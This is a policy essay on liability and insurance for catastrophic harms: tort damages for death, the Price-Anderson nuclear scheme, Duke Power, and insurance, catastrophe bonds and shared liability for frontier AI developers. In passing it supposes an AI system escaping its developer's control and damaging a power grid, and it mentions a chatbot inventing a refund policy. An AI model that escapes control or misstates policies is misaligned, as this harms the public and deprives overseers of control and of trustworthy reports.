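*The Principle of Misalignment* (Geistfeld 2011) reports that jury verdicts in New York City from 1984 to 1993 averaged more than $1 million for a wrongful death, more than $3 million for brain damage and more than $500,000 for a herniated disc. Keating's *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* repeats the first two figures but omits the word "brain", so awards for death appear to be a third of those for injury in general.

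The decades of expensive care a survivor may need could explain part of the gap between awards for brain damage and awards for death. New York's narrow rule also makes its death awards a poor guide to other states. The herniated disc award is harder to explain, since few people would consider a back injury half as bad as death. The pattern is also old. A study of American appeals from 1875 to 1905, cited by Geistfeld, found an average award of $9,107 for amputations and similarly disabling injuries, and $4,704 for deaths.

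The gap matters mainly when companies choose between precautions, since few decide to kill somebody to save money. If the blasting company can afford to prevent either one death or one case of brain damage, but not both, it has about three times as much financial reason to prevent the brain damage, based on the New York averages.

The company will also reject some precautions that are worth their cost. Suppose heavier blasting mats would cost $5,000 a year and remove a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of killing the villager. The U.S. Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so removing that risk is worth $14,200 a year. But if a death costs the company $1 million in damages, the mats save it only $1,000 a year in expected damages. It therefore won't buy them, just as a judgment-proof company wouldn't, even though it could pay the award in full.

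Negligence law is supposed to prevent this. Geistfeld argues that the duty of reasonable care takes account of the victim's lost life, although the damages do not. A court could therefore find the company careless for leaving off the mats, and the company has no right to skip them and pay damages instead. But the expected damages are only $1,000 a year, so the duty needs another means of enforcement. Geistfeld points to punitive damages and criminal prosecution, which courts reserve for serious misconduct.

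### Keating's incompleteness thesis

Keating (2003) observes in *Irreparable Injury and Extraordinary Precaution* that, under wrongful death law, the most important part of a life's value to the person living it "can be taken for free". On Keating's account, people have a right not to be carelessly injured, and tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, protects that right mainly by making injurers repair the harm they do. The courts are sensible not to order a repair that nobody can carry out, but when no repair is possible, the right loses its main protection.

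This is a problem for both of the main theories of tort law. Some scholars think tort law exists to correct injustice between injurer and victim, but money cannot correct an injustice to a victim who has died. Economists treat damages as a price that induces people to take care, but damages fall furthest short of the real loss when the harm is worst. Keating therefore calls tort law "intrinsically incomplete". Higher awards to relatives would not fix this, because their losses are different from the victim's.

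Keating also doubts that other legal remedies can fill the gap. Punitive damages and criminal penalties are mainly for seriously wrongful conduct, but ordinary carelessness can also kill, as when a driver glances away from the road for a second. A court can't forbid accidents without forbidding the activity in which they happen, and he thinks that banning mining or flying would be worse than the harm it prevented. That leaves regulation, which can set the level of precaution before anyone dies. He argues that for irreparable injuries, regulators should demand more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would justify.

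In a 2023 review on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Leslie Kendrick writes that it was already well known that money cannot fully repair some injuries. In her view, Keating adds that tort law is not even meant to fully repair the worst harms. Kendrick also wonders how he would treat irreversible losses that are not injuries to people, such as the disappearance of a species. Human extinction would raise the same question, because it would end languages, institutions and the species itself as well as billions of individual lives.

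Tort law looks more complete in Geistfeld's account than in Keating's, because Geistfeld includes the value of the lost life in the duty of care. The difference matters little for extinction, since punitive damages and prosecution both come after the harm.

### The objection from driving, building and medicine

Driving, building and medicine all kill people, and nobody compensates the dead. Most of us still think these activities are permissible, so the lack of compensation cannot be enough, on its own, to rule out a risk of extinction.

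Pointing to the size of the risk does not answer this, because most people probably face a greater lifetime chance of dying on the road than the 1 in 10,000 of the hypothetical training run.

I think the objection succeeds against the simple rule that nobody may impose a risk without being able to pay for the harm, but Keating and Geistfeld don't defend that rule. Geistfeld notes that if people could get injunctions against ordinary conduct that threatens bodily injury, courts would in effect shut down driving. Keating sees the irreparability of death as a reason to take more care, but he would let mining and flying continue. However, ordinary fatal risks may be acceptable for particular reasons, and a developer's appeal to driving works only if those reasons also apply to extinction.

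Unlike extinction, an ordinary death leaves courts and often relatives who can sue. This matters for deterrence, since even an inadequate award gives drivers and builders some reason to be careful. But the survival of relatives and courts cannot be what makes it permissible for drivers to endanger people. A driver who kills a retired person with no surviving relatives may owe almost nothing, although one ruling in AAEFE's *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury* lets an estate recover lost future earnings when no eligible relative survives. Yet nobody concludes that driving near such people is impermissible.

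Shared benefits are a better explanation. Keating says that the existence of risky activities such as mining and driving is "normally to everyone's advantage". Even someone who never drives eats food that arrives by lorry. But an AI developer can make the same claim, so this reason does not separate AI from driving. A system that cured common diseases might benefit people more than roads do. Shared benefits would favour the developer if the system benefited every person exposed by enough to outweigh the danger, which is a factual question.

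Drivers also endanger one another, and Hansson thinks this kind of exchange can make a risk fair. Extinction risk from AI is far more one-sided, because although the developer's staff would die with everybody else, the farmers and schoolchildren they endanger pose no comparable threat to them. A risk can be acceptable without such an exchange, as in surgery, where patients do not endanger their surgeons but usually consent to the operation and expect to benefit from it. An AI developer who has neither consent nor an exchange of risks cannot justify the risk by comparing it to driving or surgery.

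The losses from ordinary accidents are also limited. A crash kills a few people, and the survivors can care for the orphans and rebuild the road. This may make no difference to the person who dies, who loses their whole life in a crash just as they would in an extinction. So the limit on losses does not weaken any one victim's complaint. It matters to people who think the end of humanity would be worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years.

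I think the most important difference is that people can correct an ordinary practice after the first deaths. Railway deaths led to Lord Campbell's Act. Keating describes a more recent case, that of a Wisconsin medical technologist named Green, who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves per shift. She developed a severe allergy and asthma, and went into hospital four times. Doctors did not know about the allergy when she acquired it, and Keating thinks it may have been impossible to discover except through years of widespread use. By the trial, there was evidence that it affected 5 to 17 per cent of American health care workers, and Wisconsin's highest court held the manufacturer liable. Green's injury was irreparable, but once doctors understood the danger, hospitals could protect other workers from it.

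Society tolerates many new products on the assumption that it can find and fix mistakes, but nobody could fix anything after extinction. A developer could appeal to this assumption only if smaller failures came first and were similar enough to the fatal one to show what needed fixing.

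## Nuclear power's capped liability and government backstop

A reactor meltdown could cost far more than any utility owns, yet the United States has licensed privately owned reactors since the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 helped make this possible. It requires reactor owners to carry insurance, limits what the industry must pay after an accident, and leaves any further compensation to Congress. Some writers on AI have proposed the Act as a model, because AI developers may also cause harm they could never pay for.

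### Why Congress limited liability

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. The companies said that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that they would not build reactors if they faced unlimited liability for one. A vice president of General Electric threatened to recommend halting work on the Dresden power station, according to the ruling in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1977). Suppliers had even more reason to worry, since a firm that sold a few valves could face claims as large as those against the utility.

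The 1957 Act limited liability to $560 million per accident. Private insurers covered $60 million, the most they would sell, and the federal government promised to pay the other $500 million. In 1966 Congress made owners give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so that victims would not have to prove negligence. In 1975 it required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident occurred, which moved much of the cost from taxpayers to the industry. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court calculated that reactor owners would pay $315 million of a $560 million bill, insurers $140 million and the government $105 million.

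### The layers today

The amounts are much larger now. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays victims | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance for each site | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Charge on all 95 reactors in the scheme, after the accident | Reactor owners | About $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) |
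| Surcharge of up to 5 per cent, if the rest may fall short | Reactor owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount or source |

Only the first layer is funded before an accident, by premiums averaging about $1.5 million a year per site. Owners would fund the second layer afterwards, but none has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims could wait almost seven years for the full sum. If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary. Neighbours cannot buy their own protection, because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

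Every owner pays the same charge per reactor, including the owner of the reactor that melted down. A company whose only reactor melted down would therefore pay at most $165.9 million of a $16.3 billion bill, or about 1 per cent. It would also lose a very expensive plant, but other companies would pay most of the bill for its neighbours' losses. Each owner therefore has good reason to monitor the others but little reason to fear its own liability.

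Congress last renewed the Act in 2024, for 40 years, so the government can bring new reactors into the scheme until the end of 2065. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate. The rules count some plants made up of several small reactors as one reactor, which reduces what they would owe after an accident. A plant with six 120-megawatt units would owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million.

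Even so, some investors want more protection. *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a Financial Times report in nuclear-news, says that Japanese lenders' fear of liability for an American meltdown held up a project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. American officials had assured the lenders orally that they would owe nothing, but had not put the promise into a legal document.

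### *Duke Power* and the right to full compensation

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned plants in North and South Carolina challenged the Act. They argued that it violated the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, because an accident could destroy their property with no assurance of adequate compensation. In their complaint, they put the recoverable share of losses at about 2.5 per cent.

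The trial judge heard four days of evidence, much of it about the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study estimated that each reactor had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of an accident causing 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of property damage. The $560 million liability cap would cover 4 per cent of that damage. The physicist Henry Kendall testified that the study underestimated the chance of a core melt about tenfold. The judge declined to settle the odds but found the danger real, and "not the kind of risk which responsible government or business places upon bystanders". He ruled the cap unconstitutional in 1977.

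The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), though three justices thought the courts should not have heard the case. The other six treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which stands unless Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. They accepted that $560 million might not be enough and that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary. Congress had chosen that amount as a starting point, on the understanding that damages above it were very unlikely and that Congress would step in if they occurred.

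The Court also reasoned that, without the Act, victims would have an unlimited claim against a company that could not pay it. According to expert testimony, Duke Power could pay no more than about $200 million before becoming insolvent. With the $140 million of available insurance, victims would get at most about $340 million, well short of the $560 million that the Act guaranteed. They would also have to race each other to court before the money ran out, and those whose cancers appeared years later might get nothing. The Act lets a court set aside money for them.

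As evidence that Congress would help, the Court cited earlier relief for the victims of a dam collapse in Idaho and a fertiliser explosion in Texas City. The Texas City example offers limited reassurance, because Congress did not pass the relief act until 1955, eight years after the explosion.

The trial judge had also concluded that the cap encouraged carelessness. The justices replied that the cap left the licensing process intact, and that a utility would still risk bankruptcy from the damage to its own business. This is fair for reactors, where the accident destroys the owner's plant, but it barely addresses the extra precautions an owner would take only to protect the neighbours.

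The challengers argued that the Act could not offer them a fair exchange for their lost rights, because without the Act there would be no reactors and so no accident. The Court answered in a footnote that they had never had a right to be free of nuclear power, only a right to sue for harm, and that the Act gave them a reasonable substitute for it. The Court was comparing two ways of paying victims after an accident, while the challengers wanted to compare having an accident with not having one. The ruling establishes that Congress may expose people to a risk on these terms, but not that a payment scheme justifies the exposure.

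### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The Act's largest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurance adjusters were already offering help when the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The adjusters advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they did not spend. Some families sent back several thousand dollars in total. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses.

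By the time the last litigation over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. This was well within the $140 million available in the first layer, so neither the other reactor owners nor Congress had to contribute, and they haven't had to for any American accident since. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that the scheme can deal quickly with a limited accident, but it tells us almost nothing about how the scheme would handle a catastrophic one.

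The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation at once, is the better test of that. Japanese law did not cap liability, so the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was liable for all the damage. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public exceeded $90 billion. TEPCO could not pay that much alone, so the government set up a fund to advance it money for claims, which TEPCO and other nuclear utilities were to repay over many years. Although TEPCO was formally liable without limit, it depended on the state to compensate victims.

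Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at a combined $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to decide who paid the remaining $42 billion or more. Unlimited liability puts everything the operator owns at risk, but the operator still cannot pay more than it has. In both countries, the victims of a large enough accident therefore depend on a solvent government.

### What the cap is worth to the industry

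A liability cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against claims above it. Libertarians at the Cato Institute and environmentalists at the Union of Concerned Scientists both call this saving a subsidy, though its size is disputed.

*Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) gives one of the lowest estimates of the subsidy. It defines the subsidy as the difference between the premium for full cover and the premium for cover up to the cap, which was then about $10 billion. It concludes that the subsidy was probably less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from a new plant. One of the highest estimates, which Grist attributes to the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, is about $30 million per reactor per year in 1991 dollars. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time, that is about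 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The estimates differ so much because they depend almost entirely on the assumed chance of the very worst accidents. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021) cites an analysis of a fire in a pool of nuclear waste that would do $599 billion of property damage, of which today's cap would leave about $583 billion uncovered. If the annual chance of such a fire is 1 in 20,000 per reactor, the expected uncovered loss is about $29 million a year per reactor, close to the high estimate. If the chance is 1 in a billion, it is $583 a year. Both probabilities appear in the Reactor Safety Study, the first for a core melt that does little damage outside the plant and the second for the worst accident it considered. There have been far too few reactor disasters to show which is closer to correct for a fire like this.

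These figures also leave out most of the human loss. The same analysis predicts 143,000 cancer deaths. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so preventing those deaths would be worth about $2 trillion. Insurance premiums reflect what courts are likely to award, which for a death is usually much less than $14.2 million.

The subsidy from the liability cap may be small on average, even though the industry refused to build without it. A company may be willing to pay a low expected cost but not to accept a tiny chance of losing everything, particularly if it only supplies parts such as valves.

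Insurers might be able to cover more of the neighbours' losses than the $500 million the industry gives as its maximum. Regulators require owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own site, and the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that cover for on-site damage and lost business far exceeds that maximum. This may be because insurers find it easier to predict the cost of a ruined plant than the cost of a contaminated region.

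### Whether to copy the Act for AI

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung treat liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced AI models. They suggest the Price-Anderson Act might be a good template.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, develops a more detailed version. Only the developer of an advanced model would be liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Its liability would be strict, and it would have to carry insurance up to a cap. Trout intends this for catastrophes that insurers can still cover, and proposes that the government cover larger ones for a fee.

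Trout's main lesson from nuclear power is that insurers can make an industry safer. Reactor disasters are too rare for insurers to set premiums from past claims, so they model how accidents could happen and send engineers to inspect plants. Competing insurers usually have little reason to pay for safety research that their rivals can also use. American nuclear insurers avoid this problem by pooling their money and selling liability cover through a single organisation.

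Reactor owners also insure one another's plants through a company they own jointly. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety advice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

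Federal inspectors were watching the same plants as insurers, so it is hard to know how much insurers contributed to nuclear power's safety record. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more cautious about insurance in general, noting that cover can make policyholders less careful and that some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers. Trout now favours compulsory cover for catastrophes only, ideally from a specialised insurer jointly owned by a few major developers, but doubts that such an insurer would appear without government action. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though the company did not fund the research.

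Weil rejects the nuclear model, arguing that it makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to pay victims, because it passes the cost of the worst accidents to the public. That may be tolerable for reactors, since regulators know how to make them safe. Nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so Weil wants developers to have a financial reason to look for new safety methods. A cap weakens that reason for the accidents that would cause the greatest losses.

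Whether a cap weakens the incentive depends on how much the developer could have paid without one. Suppose that, in Weil's example of a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the law caps liability at $200 billion and requires insurance up to that amount.

| What the developer could pay | Its expected liability without a cap or insurance | Fair premium under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $100 million | $400 million |
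| $600 billion | $1.2 billion | $400 million |

For the smaller company, the scheme quadruples the cost of taking the risk, because the company must now insure against losses it could never have paid. This supports Trout, who argues that compulsory insurance with a cap well above a company's means is better than nominally unlimited liability that bankruptcy limits in practice. For the larger company, the scheme cuts the cost by two-thirds, which supports Weil. Neither company pays for the full expected harm of $2 billion. As with the blasting company's bunker, the premium encourages safety only if the insurer can check the precautions, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make the product safe.

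Trout also argues for a cap because raising it far above some level, such as $200 billion, would probably make developers do less without making them more careful. That would be a loss in most industries, and Trout thinks AI's potential benefits to others justify keeping premiums affordable. But if nobody knows how to make an activity safe, doing less of it may be the best precaution available, so this argument for a cap is weakest for the systems that worry Weil most.

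### What a meltdown leaves standing

The second layer of the American scheme works because the owners of more than 90 other reactors can still pay after one meltdown. If five major AI developers had to cover the same $15.8 billion, each would owe about $3.2 billion. If a catastrophe ruined all five, none could pay. A government could still finance compensation, as Japan's did after Fukushima.

In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap partly because victims would do better under the Act than by suing a bankrupt utility. That reasoning would not apply to human extinction, because no government would remain to pay compensation and victims would receive nothing with or without the Act.

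The scheme could still reduce the risk before an accident, because a regulator could refuse a licence and an insurer could inspect a laboratory. But the insurer would not raise the premium to reflect the chance of extinction, since nobody would be alive to make a claim.

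## Commercial insurance for AI catastrophes

American reactor owners can buy liability insurance partly because the law limits what a meltdown could cost their insurers. AI developers have no comparable legal protection. If a developer caused a catastrophe, the victims would depend on its own money and whatever insurance it had been able to buy on the ordinary market.

### What makes a risk insurable

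An insurer collects many small premiums and pays out a few large claims. This works best when losses are independent, the insurer can estimate how often they will happen and how large they will be, and its capital can cover the worst year's claims.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 blasting companies, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of an accident that costs $1 million. Expected claims are $100 million a year, and if the accidents are independent, the total will hardly ever exceed $130 million. Now suppose the 10,000 customers are firms that all use one AI model, and there is a 1 per cent chance a year that a flaw in it costs every one of them $1 million. Expected claims are still $100 million a year, but in a bad year the insurer owes $10 billion. The insurer therefore needs far more capital, and has to charge customers for the cost of holding that capital. The second case is closer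 to the real market. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments.

The frequency of AI accidents is hard to estimate because the technology changes so fast. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so last year's insurance claims involved very different systems from today's. Losses also vary enormously in size. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

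Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that people make too much of the lack of claims data, since every new risk starts without it and insurers can cheaply test AI systems before anything goes wrong. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers had very little data but put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. This is decent evidence that insurers can price rare disasters, but we know their estimate was good only because accidents followed, and nobody could check an estimate of the chance of extinction that way.

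Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cause losses below about $50 billion, and almost none above that. For comparison, they estimate that the United States lost tens of billions of dollars in the CrowdStrike computer outage of 2024, about $150 billion in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Insurers also need to see how careful their customers are. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied the industry's standard nine-part test to generative AI. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three parts outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on the insurer's ability to learn what the customer knows, and passed only one cleanly. The test covered ordinary business uses, and a catastrophe would be harder to insure.

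### What insurers sell in late 2026

Much of businesses' AI cover is accidental. As of March 2026, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) came from policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, according to Trout and colleagues.

Insurers are now moving to remove that cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Those filing include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI claims, and AIG says it has no current plans to use it. Standard policies still generally cover injuries and property damage from defective AI.

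The exclusions were still spreading in November. Lucas found them in both general liability and professional policies, and warned that most customers had not checked (*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026). Hinton reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, 2026). She has a commercial interest in the problem, since her company aims to supply the evidence insurers need to price AI risk.

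A few firms sell insurance that explicitly covers AI. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover.

When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company said its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) points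 out that insurance did not fully cover even the copyright settlement.

Developers can pay much more than their insurers can. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But victims might not get all of it, because Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

### A coverage tower for a frontier developer

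Large companies often buy insurance in layers, which insurers call a coverage tower. Each layer pays only once the one beneath it has run out. Trout and colleagues sketch a tower for the developers of the most advanced AI models. Conventional insurers would pay the first losses, followed by a mutual (a non-profit insurer that the developers own together), investors in catastrophe bonds, other AI firms, and finally the government.

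The sketch gives no dollar amounts for these layers, so the table below adds them. Conventional insurers pay up to $0.3 billion, which is OpenAI's reported cover. Bond investors pay up to $0.5 billion, the top of the range that AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) gives for a first round of bonds. The other limits are invented. The mutual pays up to $10 billion, and the developer that caused the harm pays up to $40 billion. Other firms pay up to $30 billion, but only after that developer has used up its own money.

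| Who pays | $20 billion catastrophe | $100 billion catastrophe | $1 trillion catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional insurers | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Developers' mutual | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Bond investors | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The responsible developer | $9.2 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Other AI firms | Nothing | $30 billion | $30 billion |
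| Government | Nothing | $19.2 billion | $919.2 billion |

On these figures, private money covers the smallest catastrophe in full, about four-fifths of the middle one and 8 per cent of the largest. If the mutual were ten times as large, the government would still owe more than $800 billion of the $1 trillion.

Insurance could not compensate anyone after extinction, but Trout and colleagues suggest that covering risks correlated with extinction may help control them. An insurer that would have to pay if an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged a power grid has a reason to demand better safeguards, and those safeguards might also prevent a worse catastrophe.

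### Catastrophe bonds

With a catastrophe bond, investors take on the risk instead of an insurer. They pay money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a disaster defined in the bond's terms happens, some or all of the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. Because the money is set aside before any harm occurs, a developer's bankruptcy would not prevent the payout.

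AI Frontiers assumes that bond investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top for the uncertainty. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 per cent a year, and developers would pay five to seven times what they could expect to get back. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on coupons, their $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is at most a tenth of the $50 billion at which private insurance is likely to run out.

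A catastrophe bond has to specify in advance what triggers payment. The trigger could be a court award of damages, which is accurate but slow. It could instead be a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but it is hard to pick events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A bond could also pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids disputes over which company was at fault, but gives each company less reason to be careful.

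To restore that incentive, AI Frontiers would tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety rating. Regulators could also make bonds a condition of a licence. AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that a catastrophe was more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. But demand could also be weak because investors know much less about the models than developers do, as Trout and colleagues point out, or because a disaster would probably hurt investors' technology shares at the same time.

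The bond's price would indicate almost nothing about the risk of extinction, because an investor who would die in the catastrophe loses nothing extra by owning the bond and so has no reason to ask for a higher coupon for that risk. Even if the money were still in its account after extinction, nobody would be alive to release or receive it.

### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when an AI company cannot pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier companies should have to pay the rest. The proposal is modelled on the state funds that protect customers of failed insurers. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. In the $100 billion example, $49.2 billion remains unpaid after the responsible developer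 runs out of money. A company that accounted for 40 per cent of the other firms' combined riskiness would have to pay about $19.7 billion of that, if it had enough money.

The scheme can cover harms up to the combined wealth of the industry. For companies like Anthropic, this could be hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than insurers or bondholders would offer. But a serious AI disaster would probably reduce the value of every AI company just when the victims needed the money.

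Like the shared charge on reactor owners, the scheme does little to deter the company that causes the harm, but it gives competitors a reason to monitor that company. Friedman expects the companies to also share safety tools and agree on outside audits, perhaps with an exemption from competition law. Monitoring works only to the extent that companies let rivals see what they are doing.

In the simplest version of Friedman's scheme, other AI companies pay only after the responsible company has exhausted its own resources, so it cannot pass costs to competitors while it is still solvent. He allows for exceptions, such as saving a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough. An exception would weaken the company's incentive to be careful, though the other companies could lend the money instead of giving it. He also notes that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held AI companies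 liable.

Extinction would destroy the other companies too, so their shared liability gives them no financial reason to stop a rival from risking extinction, except that the same recklessness might cause smaller disasters they would have to help pay for.

### Do insurers make companies safer?

Insurance can make customers less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter it with inspections, safety conditions and higher premiums for careless customers. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall when customers had too little reason to be careful before they were insured and insurers do enough to correct this. Frontier developers seem to meet the first condition because they are racing for market share, competitors benefit from their safety research, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurance adds less when a product harms its own buyers, who can switch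 to another seller, but bystanders to a catastrophe cannot protect themselves this way.

Anaesthesia is one of the better examples of insurers improving safety. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled their claims records and worked out safer practices, and the insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 per cent for doctors who adopted them. Trout and colleagues report that the death rate fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Other medical advances may explain part of the fall. The insurers also had a long series of separate deaths to learn from, which an AI catastrophe would not provide.

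The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that AI insurers will price cover in ways that make developers safer, because of what happened with insurance against hacking. In their 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, they conclude that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents, because they do not expect insurers to produce it.

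Trout concedes that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. After some hacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the customer's legal risk, but the customer learned less about how to prevent another attack.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved: they now scan customers' systems continuously, require basic protections such as multi-factor authentication, and make a profit. The profit shows that premiums cover claims, but customers may be no safer. Trout's stronger point is that even crude premiums, based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its models, would make reckless expansion more expensive.

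The two sides agree that insurers will not do this well without government help. Trout would not let developers meet an insurance requirement through a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive adds no outside money and has little independence from the company it is supposed to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

Policy limits also recreate Shavell's judgment-proof problem, because they cap an insurer's losses just as an injurer's assets cap the injurer's. An insurer that owes at most $300 million has a financial reason to make disasters less likely, but not to pay for a precaution that only stops a $300 million disaster from getting larger.

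Several of the people who make the case for AI insurance would gain from a larger market. Trout works for AIUC. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes AIUC as a firm that certifies and insures AI agents. AIUC published *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose co-authors include Weil, AIUC's Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all the co-authors endorse every claim. According to Fortune (2025), Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Schwarcz and Wolff teach at universities.

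These ties matter most for figures that are hard to check. AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of American economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. It took an International Monetary Fund forecast, moved the country's AI readiness score from 0.77 down to 0.71 and up to 0.79, and assumed that output would change in proportion. The calculation does not measure how much insurance would change the score.

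### If the law required insurance and nobody sold it

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. If no insurer offered the required cover, developers would have to stop. Nearly all major oil terminals likewise require tankers to have liability insurance, according to CSIS, so when the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for shipments of Iranian oil in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it.

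The effect of an insurance requirement on AI developers would depend on the amount and on what counted as insurance. OpenAI could apparently meet a $300 million requirement already. No developer could buy $50 billion of cover today. If the law accepted a company's own assets instead, a developer with $131 billion could continue, but smaller rivals would have to stop. Trout suggests that if developers failed to form a mutual, the government could more or less force insurers to offer cover through a joint pool. Developers could then buy cover, though at higher premiums.

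There is a case for letting the ban take effect. If no insurer will cover a risk at a price the developer would pay, it seems unfair to make bystanders bear it without payment. The ban would end once the developer persuaded someone to insure the risk, which puts the burden of proof on the company creating the danger.

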